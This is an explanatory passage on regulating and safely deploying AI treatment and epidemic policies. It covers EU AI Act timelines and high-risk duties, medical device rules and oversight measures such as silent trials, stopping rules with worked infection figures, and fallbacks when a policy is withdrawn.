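The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules for these systems, but its main duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. The Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time.

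The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components in robot-assisted surgery and some systems that control access to essential public services. A treatment policy could be covered as part of a medical device, but a tool that advises a government on lockdowns does not clearly fit any listed use, even though its advice could affect millions of people.

For high-risk systems, the 2024 Act requires risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. Developers must test against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, and monitor performance after release. People overseeing the system must be able to stop it safely and understand the danger of trusting it too much.

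These duties allow for evidence about behaviour over time, which the logs would help to provide. But the Act does not specifically require a developer to examine the sequence of actions within an execution, so the developer could choose totals as its measures. Technical standards might be more specific, but by October 2026 only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

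Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform treatment decisions can already count as a medical device, with stricter assessment where a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Manufacturers need clinical evidence and must keep monitoring the product after sale. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. However, that condition concerns individual recommendations, and an abrupt change of dose is visible only when two recommendations are compared.

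IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for machines that adjust treatment automatically, uses measures such as overshoot (how far a patient's condition goes past its target) and settling time (how long it takes to settle). Similar measures would suit a sepsis policy that only advises doctors, because its advice can also swing from one extreme to the other.

### Introducing the policy and knowing when to stop

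Zhao recommends following retrospective tests with a silent trial, in which the policy makes recommendations that nobody follows, before the policy influences decisions. A silent trial of the epidemic policy would show it recommending an end to all limits in week 14. The trial could not show the wave that would follow, because the government would have kept the limits in place.

Once the policy is in use, staff should monitor its actions, the outcomes, data quality and how often people overrule it. Zhao says a material change should lead to a review, a return to the previous system or a new evaluation. A planner can make this more definite by writing a stopping rule in advance and naming the person who will apply it.

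One rule might restore strict limits after new infections rise for two weeks in a row. The example policy would trigger it at the end of week 15, and strict limits would return in week 16. From week 14 onwards, about 5,000 people would catch the virus and 100 would go to hospital. If the rule used hospital admissions instead, it would trigger only at the end of week 17, and the totals would be 23,000 infections and 460 admissions. Infections are harder to count than admissions, but an earlier warning could justify the cost of more testing.

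A rule this simple would also cause false alarms. If weekly counts varied randomly around a constant level, any three in a row would have a one-in-six chance of being in rising order. Requiring each rise to be at least 20% would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a slow wave.

The planner must also decide what replaces the policy when it stops. Keeping its latest action in place would leave the country open in the middle of a wave, and suddenly withdrawing a vasopressor would be dangerous. In the epidemic, the fallback could be the last set of limits under which infections were falling. In intensive care, it would be a doctor who already knows the patient and can change the dose gradually.
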